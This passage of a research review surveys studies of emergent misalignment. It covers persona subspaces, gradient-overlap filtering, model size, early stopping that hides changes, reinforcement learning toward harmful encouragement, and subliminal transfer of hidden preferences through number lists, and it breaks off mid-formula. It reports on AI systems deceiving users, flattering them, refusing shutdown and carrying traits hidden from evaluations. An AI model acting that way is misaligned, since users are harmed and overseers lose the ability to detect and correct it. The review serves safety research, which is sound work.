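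Nadaf argues that the pull supports the inference account because it exists before training. This is weak evidence, because the residue account also requires the behaviours to share weights from the start, as in the three-weight example. The effect of intent on identical code distinguishes the two accounts better.

### Gradient overlap as a filter

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, measured gradient overlap in models already trained on insecure code. They collected each model's misaligned answers to questions outside programming and compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure training examples. A randomly drawn insecure example had greater overlap than a randomly drawn secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. The sign agrees with Nadaf's, but overlap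 in a finished model doesn't show that the same overlap guided its training.

They also used overlap to filter Tulu 3, an ordinary fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained three small models on the rest. They then tested the models with an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo model. Removing examples at random, or removing those a language model judged unsafe, worked less well.

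The filter removed a disproportionate share of simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems, among other kinds of example. This suggests that some ordinary training data weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests, although Reddy and colleagues did not show which features of the examples are responsible. Although they computed all the gradients with one small Qwen model, the overlap was similar enough across model families to be useful. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the examples of bad advice with the most influence on misalignment differ from model to model.

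### Removing and adding the persona subspace

Nadaf looked directly for the model's representation of a text's writer. The model first wrote neutral answers to questions about medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a description of a reckless, harmful writer and once after a description of a cautious, helpful one. The answer was identical both times, so differences in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) came from the description.

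For each subject, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which together form a persona subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the corresponding subspace for style, so the persona subspaces captured more than writing style. The model had received no harmful fine-tuning at this point.

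To remove the subspace from an activation vector $h$, Nadaf used the projection

$$h\leftarrow h-QQ^{\top}h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the directions to remove. Applying this at three layers throughout a harmful fine-tuning run prevented broad misalignment. Nadaf also tried three other interventions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
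| Remove it from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | about a third fewer | no reduction with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | no misaligned answers with a random vector |

The results for activations are strong evidence that the subspace plays a causal role. Nadaf fixed the subspace before training any misaligned model, so it can't merely describe the damage afterwards. The result for weight gradients shows that the shared part of the network is hard to isolate in the weights. Training can change activity along a direction without changing the weights that most obviously write to it. The weight experiment also trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the activation experiment, so the two differ in more than where the projection acts.

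The projection also removed the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The model followed its harmful training on 90% of questions in the training subject without the projection, and on none with it. Nadaf scored this behaviour on the same alignment scale as the broad misconduct, so a general rise in alignment would lower both. The projection may have removed a tendency to misbehave, or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes an experiment on a similar ambiguity, which would test whether training can shift the assistant towards a harmful character while the model still keeps different characters distinct.

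Nadaf measured only one model, which had already learned to follow instructions, so the measurements can't show whether earlier training on ordinary text created the subspace. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found signs of a related direction in Qwen2.5-32B before instruction training. But pushing that version of the model along the direction mostly made its answers incoherent, so it may have contained the representation without being able to turn it into coherent misconduct.

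Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also traced such features to earlier training. In four open models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind the misconduct and found many stories about villains and domination.

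### Whether harmful datasets push the same way

The inference account predicts that different harmful datasets will change a model similarly. Nadaf cites a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, which found that different narrow tasks update overlapping parts of the weight space. Nadaf also found that the activation shifts in the three published models trained on harmful advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

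Training on financial advice also raised the margin on medical prompts by 51. Medical training raised it on financial prompts too, but by only 11.

These three datasets all consist of questions from people seeking advice, so their shared format could explain some of the agreement. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared them with datasets in other formats. For each fine-tuned model they computed a misalignment direction from its activations, and then measured the cosines between these directions:

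| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

So the direction of the side effects depended heavily on format. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice or conversation also roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

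An intervention confirmed that the directions are not interchangeable. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. A developer who relied on one direction for every model could therefore make a model more misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt reached a similar conclusion with a stricter comparison. Ordinary cosines can exaggerate similarity because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. After correcting for this, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and medical advice. The cosines for the other pairs of datasets, which included financial and sports advice, were positive but small, between 0.03 and 0.12.

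Training on different harmful datasets can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal changes. Insecure code and bad medical advice both make models more hostile to users, but their misalignment directions in OLMo are nearly perpendicular. This result does not fit the strong form of the inference account, in which one "bad author" setting explains everything, but it does fit a weaker form with several partly related representations of bad authors.

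### Repeat runs and the training method

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure and secure code several times, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which updates all the original weights. They recorded how the model's average activations shifted and separated two components of that shift. One points from the instruction-trained model towards the version before instruction training, and measures a general loss of alignment training. The other points towards misaligned answers, and measures movement towards a bad persona.

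All the instruction-trained models moved back towards the earlier version to a similar degree, with cosines of about 0.75 to 0.80, for both secure and insecure code and both training methods. But with LoRA, movement towards the bad persona appeared only for insecure code, and this difference held across five random seeds.

Full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the bad persona. The average cosine over four seeds was −0.07 for both kinds of code, so this reversal came from the training method, not the security flaws. In the main experiment, the instruction-trained model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

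As in Nadaf's measurements, training produced a large change that didn't depend on what the data implied and a smaller one that did, though the smaller one also depended on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA, which trains few parameters, reuses a persona the model already has, while full fine-tuning trains enough of them to learn a separate solution for insecure code. This explanation doesn't extend to every dataset, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model misaligned about 22% of the time.

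Repeat runs agreed in sign, but their internal changes differed. The misalignment directions from different LoRA runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The size of the effect also varied, since one of four runs produced too few misaligned answers to estimate the direction from.

Knowing the direction is also not enough to control the result. Drake and Eberstadt trained a smaller Qwen model (seven billion weights) on bad medical advice while pushing its activations away from the bad persona. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three seeds, whereas pushing in random directions gave a rate of 19% or less. They think the optimizer compensated for the push by strengthening the persona. Nadaf's projection didn't have this effect, perhaps because it removed the activity along those directions instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

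Results from a single training run can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that cosines between successive stages of LoRA training did not reliably track changes in behaviour. A few good examples had also seemed to reverse misalignment quickly, but this was largely an effect of answer length. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

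### Which prompts change, and by how much

Li and colleagues tested whether the original model's activations could predict where misconduct would appear. They used 822 prompts from real chatbot users that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured how far each prompt's activation lay from the average for the training prompts. They then trained the models and scored their answers.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The original models showed almost no such pattern. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

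Instructing a model to be evil also made its answers harmful, but their harmfulness had no consistent relation to the distance from the training data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, has its strongest effect on inputs that the model represents in much the same way as the training examples, so it is not equivalent to making the model act as an evil character everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues found related evidence in Qwen models. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions afterwards. Prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar ways. However, the model's state before fine-tuning doesn't fully determine the result, because different datasets lead to different patterns of misconduct in the same model.

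The overall amount of spread is more predictable than the answer to any one question. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice or on excessive flattery. They compared the rate of the behaviour in the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with its rate in another subject, $p_{\text{out}}$, and found that many runs followed the relation

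$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. Suppose the slope $b$ is 0.5 and the rate of unsafe advice is 50% in the training subject and 16% elsewhere. If more training raises the first rate to 84%, the second rises to about 31%.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, one line fitted all five models well. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by reducing what the model learned.

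Training only the last three layers changed the line for unsafe advice, so that less of it spread once the model had learned the behaviour well. It made little difference for flattery, which occurred about as often in other subjects as in the training subject. LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar slopes in Qwen2.5-14B, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found a reversal with insecure code. The choice between them may therefore matter more when the harm is hidden in code than when the training answers are openly bad advice.

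### Which signs are predictable

Harmful behaviour is the most predictable part of the side effect. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets, and all six made it give harmful answers to a wide range of questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the most harmful one, which gave rates of harmful answers between 65% and 97%.

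Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a description of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, although their answers could be just as harmful. So even a trait that seems closely tied to misconduct, such as describing oneself as misaligned, can depend on the dataset.

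When a model is trained on openly harmful advice, a developer can predict that misconduct will spread to other subjects and, with some calibration, estimate how much. With insecure code, even the direction of the internal change can depend on the training method. Developers need to test separately for accompanying traits, such as how the model describes itself.

None of this shows whether maths training increases or decreases honesty or rudeness. A correct solution is little evidence of whether its author is kind or honest, so the inference account makes no clear prediction. The residue account allows an effect in either direction, and the generic pull that Nadaf measured poorly predicted conduct.

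## Whether larger models show broader side effects: models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Many of the experiments described so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters (weights), while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. Side effects could be narrower or broader in those larger models, and there are arguments for both.

A model with more parameters can keep behaviours more separate. If the gradients of two behaviours pointed in random directions, the cosine between them would typically be about 13 times smaller in a model with 671 billion parameters than in one with 4 billion. Real gradients aren't random, though. In a model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf measured cosines of around 0.02, roughly 2,000 times the size expected by chance, so the behaviours were far less separate than the model's size allowed.

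Larger models may also learn more abstract concepts. A small model trained on bad medical advice might learn something about sentences that mention pills, while a large one might learn something about harming whoever asks for help, which applies to far more situations.

### Which training text influences an answer

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found signs of growing abstraction. An influence function estimates how a model's answers would change if its developers added a given piece of text to the training data. For a training text $z$ and an answer $z'$, the influence is, up to sign and scale,

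$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Without $H^{-1}$, the expression would be the gradient overlap. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the training data constrain the model less.

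The team studied models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One answer they traced was an assistant's refusal to be shut down, which included a wish to continue existing. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. In the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man near death in a desert.

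Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same work, describes a test in which researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the ten most influential English passages affected the translations. The influence was considerably stronger in larger models.

A larger model may have more side effects between texts with related meanings but fewer between texts that merely look alike, so greater abstraction doesn't simply mean broader side effects. The passage about bishops influenced the small model's answer because of shared wording, and such accidental links were no longer among the strongest in the largest model.

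These results concern pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text, and the method captures only small changes around the finished weights. High influence scores can also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed all sentences with a particular grammatical construction or fact from the training data of small models. They retrained the models to check which abilities depended on those sentences, then tested whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

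### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein directly tested how model size affects emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, but the alignment data are missing for one model's second run.

Each model completed their 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code. Subtracting in this way removes the general damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. Asterisks mark gaps that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

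| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
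| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | not available |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, had a significant positive gap with both seeds. GPT-4o's gap was 2.38. Size and gap correlated at 0.67 across the 13 models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

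A few very large models account for much of the result for code. Among the nine open models below 200 billion parameters, the average gaps in the table correlate with size at only about 0.32. Models of equal size also differ a lot. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of about 1.5, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had almost none. DeepSeek-V3.1's average gap was twice that of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the version without instruction training.

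Seeds also matter, but the count of consistent models makes their effect look larger than it is. Llama-3.1-70B was not counted as consistent because its first gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The three models with a significant positive gap for only one seed all lacked instruction training. Their scores seem to have been noisier, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's gap of 1.34 was not significant even though Qwen3-235B's smaller gap of 1.02 was.

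Models that began better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. The correlation between a model's initial alignment and its change in alignment was −0.60, and it stayed the same after Schreiber and Goldstein controlled for size. But initial alignment barely predicted the alignment gap between training on insecure code and training on secure code, with a correlation of −0.15. Well-aligned models probably lose more alignment from fine-tuning in general, including on secure code, and they also have more to lose.

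### What else differs between large and small models

The largest models in the comparison come from a few families, so the effect of size is hard to separate from how each developer built and trained its models. Schreiber and Goldstein also used rules of thumb to set each model's learning rate, which can have a large effect on the gap. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model still learned 97.7% of the task. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from differences in learning rate.

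It is also unclear how to measure size, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein counted total parameters, reasoning that all of them may affect what a model learns. Counting only active parameters, the largest open models would be the two 70-billion Llama models. One of these had a significant positive gap with one of two seeds, and the other had no significant positive gap with either. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so the correlation uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

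### Stopping before the side effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved the open models several times during their roughly 40 training steps. In seven runs, training on insecure code led to a significant positive gap by the end. For each of these runs, they found the last saved version without a significant gap and measured how much of the task it had learned, as the share of the run's total decline in code security that had already occurred.

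On average, these versions had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided emergent misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. In the other two, the versions had learned 75% and 87% of the task. The separation was clearest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which by step 8 had learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other, before either run had a significant gap.

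In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, nearly all of the final gap of 3.06 developed while the model learned the last 7% of the task. This timing counts against a fixed link between the skill and the side effect. If misconduct always rose in proportion to the model's skill at writing insecure code, most of it would have appeared earlier.

Part of the delay could arise even with a fixed link. In the three-weight example, B's log-odds always rise half as much as A's. When A's probability has risen by 93% of its total gain, B's has risen by only 58% of its own, because A's probability levels off near 100% while its log-odds keep rising. Longer training or a rarer B would lengthen the delay. The significance test also adds to the delay because it can miss a small gap.

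Depending on the seed, the same model can pick up the same side effect early or late while learning the same skill, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed link between the two. Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became significantly less truthful after learning only about 6% of the insecure-code task. With the other, it learned the whole task first. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly less truthful after learning 0% of the task with one seed and 93% with the other.

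The decline in truthfulness generally tracked progress on the training task more closely than the decline in alignment did, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.07. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer in meaning to the training task change first. Hiding a vulnerability from a user is a form of deception, so untruthfulness is closer to it in meaning than threatening violence is.

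Early stopping was much less useful for medical advice. The alignment gap became significant after an average of 39% of the fall in training loss, and no model completed 90% of that fall before the gap became significant. This fits the link between loss and misalignment that Zhang and colleagues found. How closely the side effect follows the skill seems to depend on how much the training data resemble the test questions.

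A model can also pass the alignment test early in training and still have changed in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told them to be malicious or evil or to write insecure code. The results showed that early stopping had mostly hidden the change in Qwen3-235B. With these prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code.

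The result for DeepSeek-V3.1 was more encouraging, because stopping early seems to have prevented much of the change. When told to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained model. The results for Qwen3-235B fit Nadaf's finding that misaligned answers can become much more probable with little visible change in behaviour.

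### Small models and other training data

The threshold of 200 billion parameters applies only to insecure code, if it applies at all. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models significantly more misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters.

The paper that introduced the datasets of harmful medical, financial and sports advice had already tested them on nine smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on each dataset made every model misaligned to some extent. A Llama model with one billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. Misalignment tended to increase slightly with size, but it also varied by model family, and the Gemma models changed much less than the others.

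The training format may explain why small models respond to bad advice more than to insecure code. Li and colleagues found that the same harmful content has a weaker effect when written as code. A model could connect bad medical advice with other bad advice without a very abstract concept of harm, whereas linking insecure code to a threat of violence may take a larger model. This hypothesis would explain a size threshold for code, but not why the effect of medical advice correlated even more strongly with model size.

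Other comparisons show conflicting trends among smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite *Thought Crime* (2025) by Chua and colleagues, in which training on bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version at most 9%. They also cite Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which found less misalignment in larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The correlation between size and misalignment was −0.63 but not significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

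Most of these studies use a single misalignment score, which measures the strength of the side effect better than its breadth. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it did afterwards, the shift is

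$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

This is the increase as a share of the room left for it. A rise from 60% to 77% gives a shift of 0.425, because the rate could have risen by at most 40 percentage points. The last column counts the behaviours with a shift of at least 0.1, as a rough measure of breadth:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift | Behaviours that shifted by 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
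| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | 6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | 7 |

Neither the strength nor the breadth of the side effects is clearly related to model size. The correlation between average shift and parameter count is about −0.06. The two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount, and the larger Qwen3 model shifted less than the smaller one. Gemma-4-31B had a narrow side effect, becoming more deceptive but changing little in any other respect.

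Two of the most extreme results may have technical causes. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be due to incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have limited what it learned.

Domingues and colleagues used one learning rate and one seed for every model, and none of their models had more than 70 billion parameters. Their results therefore count against a steady increase with size, but not against the strong effects that Schreiber and Goldstein found above 200 billion.

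The same study also shows that a comparison of model sizes can miss side effects if it uses only the eight standard questions from the original experiment. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, but their shift for discrimination was 0.18. Models trained on bad maths answers also scored zero, but their shift for deception was 0.31.

### Size under reinforcement learning

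In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each with three seeds. The models talked to simulated users in three settings. In Therapy Talk, the model acted as a therapy chatbot. In Action Advice, it was a general assistant for users considering a harmful habit, such as smoking. In the third setting, users asked for its views on politics.

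Half of the users wanted encouragement or agreement, and the others were open to balanced advice. A Llama model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and this prediction was the reward. A different model scored how strongly each answer encouraged harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, took the user's side. The researchers subtracted the second group's average score from the first group's and recorded the largest difference during training.

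The effect of size depended on the setting. The last column gives the share of variation in reward that the harm score explained by itself, among answers to users who wanted encouragement:

| Setting | Correlation of size with harmful conduct | Variation in reward explained by harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | 5% |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | 29% |
| Political questions | +0.72 | 65% |

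These correlations don't measure hitchhiking, because the harmful conduct could itself earn reward, which is a direct effect. But models could also earn reward without causing harm. Asking the user questions raised the reward in the two advice settings, and in Therapy Talk the larger models generally earned high rewards with answers that were much less harmful. The political result is less robust than the other two, because leaving out a single model could reduce its correlation to 0.12.

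Eshuijs and colleagues then made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk, one step at a time. Describing the model as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlation came close to the negative one in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, but they are also better at noticing when a user's tone invites approval.

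Size alone did not protect models in Therapy Talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction or safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models did little or no harm. Safety training can protect a model by making harmful answers too rare for GRPO to sample and reinforce. This protection can fail during a run. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in harmful conduct for the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smaller Qwen models.

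The measure of harmful conduct also can't show how far a side effect spreads. If encouragement learned from one group of users had carried over to the others, the difference between the groups would have shrunk, so a large difference means the model kept the two kinds of conversation apart. In Action Advice, larger models separated them better, which led to more harm to the users who wanted encouragement.

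## Reinforcement learning from a judge with a hidden preference

In the experiments with simulated users, harmful answers could themselves earn reward. A cleaner test of shared weights would reward a model only for text with no visible connection to the behaviour under study. Research on subliminal learning led to such a test. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers that the other model generated.

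### A preference passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps of a subliminal learning experiment. A teacher and a student start as copies of the same model. The teacher gets a system prompt stating that it loves cats, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student learns to reproduce 10,000 of the remaining answers by supervised fine-tuning, without the system prompt. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

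Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. Teacher and student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The matrix $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs that the student will copy, with respect to every weight. After the teacher's training, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step towards matching them moves the student by

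$$\delta=\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \langle\Delta,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points partly along it unless that change leaves the copied outputs the same.

The three-weight example shows why the sign is now fixed. Suppose a teacher learns behaviour A, and a student with the same starting weights copies only the teacher's log-odds for behaviour B. Learning A shifts the teacher's B in proportion to the overlap $\varphi_A\cdot\varphi_B$. Copying that shift moves the student's A in proportion to the shift times the same overlap. The student's A therefore changes in proportion to the square of the overlap, and rises even if the overlap is negative. With different starting weights, the two overlaps would differ, and their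 product could have either sign.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same structure for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits, and a student with the same initial weights is then trained to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognizes digits much better than chance, although it has never trained on a digit or a label.

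The theorem covers only a small first step. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with digits, students learned less once the teacher's weights had moved too far. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* gives a condition for longer runs, which is that the total push towards the trait over all steps must exceed the accumulated remainder from everything else. This condition applies to the path that training actually took, so it can't be used to predict the outcome.

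For the student to pick up the teacher's change, the copied outputs must also carry information about it. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to copy only its digit outputs on images of digits. With a very narrow network, the student made the same mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. Wider networks passed on less of the mistake, and two convolutional networks passed on almost none.

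### Limits of the effect in language models

A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the cat experiment. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The transfer also needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the small but consistent updates along the vector.

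The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappears with full fine-tuning and depends on the size of the LoRA. It also depends on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama-3 students.

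### Scores in place of text

All of these students imitated a teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. These students trained only on text they had written themselves, and a judge scored each text with a single number.

The student wrote a list of either invented words or numbers such as 3.72, and the rules excluded the animals' names. The judge was a copy of the student's original model with a preference for one animal. The preference came either from a system prompt beginning "You love elephants" or from fine-tuning on 400 questions about preferences. Each list's score was the log-probability that the judge assigned to it, except that a list that broke the rules got the lowest score in its group. Each run had 80 steps, and in each step the student wrote eight lists for each of 32 prompts. A KL penalty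 discouraged the student from moving away from the starting model.

Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals make 48 settings. Kim and Choi excluded two of these settings before training because most of the student's initial lists broke the rules.

They also checked the 2.6 million recorded number lists for hints, and none contained an animal's name. In one setting with invented words, Qwen often wrote words like "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge that preferred slugs gave these words higher scores. The results for the other settings still held when this setting was excluded.

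### Two judges for every comparison

A student's preference between two animals can change for reasons unrelated to the judge. Kim and Choi therefore trained two students from the same weights and prompts, for example one with a judge that preferred sloths and one with a judge that preferred lemurs. They then measured each student's own preference on 40 test items that were not part of the training:

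$$B=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[\log\pi_\theta(\text{sloth}\mid q)-\log\pi_\theta(\text{lemur}\mid q)\big]$$

The changes in $B$ under the two judges give a common movement $C$ and a transfer $S$:

$$C=\tfrac12(\Delta B_{\text{sloth}}+\Delta B_{\text{lemur}}),\qquad S=\tfrac12(\Delta B_{\text{sloth}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur}})$$

In one setting, Llama students wrote numbers for judges with system prompts. Over the first eight pairs of runs, $B$ fell by an average of 0.595 under the sloth judge and 0.772 under the lemur judge, so $S$ was +0.089 and $C$ was −0.683. Both students moved towards lemurs, but the transfer was positive because the student with the sloth judge moved less.

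### The overlap formula for a preference

The general formula for the side effects of a policy-gradient update also applies to $B$:

$$\Delta B\approx\alpha\sum_i A_i\,k_i,\qquad k_i=\big\langle\nabla_\theta B,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\big\rangle$$

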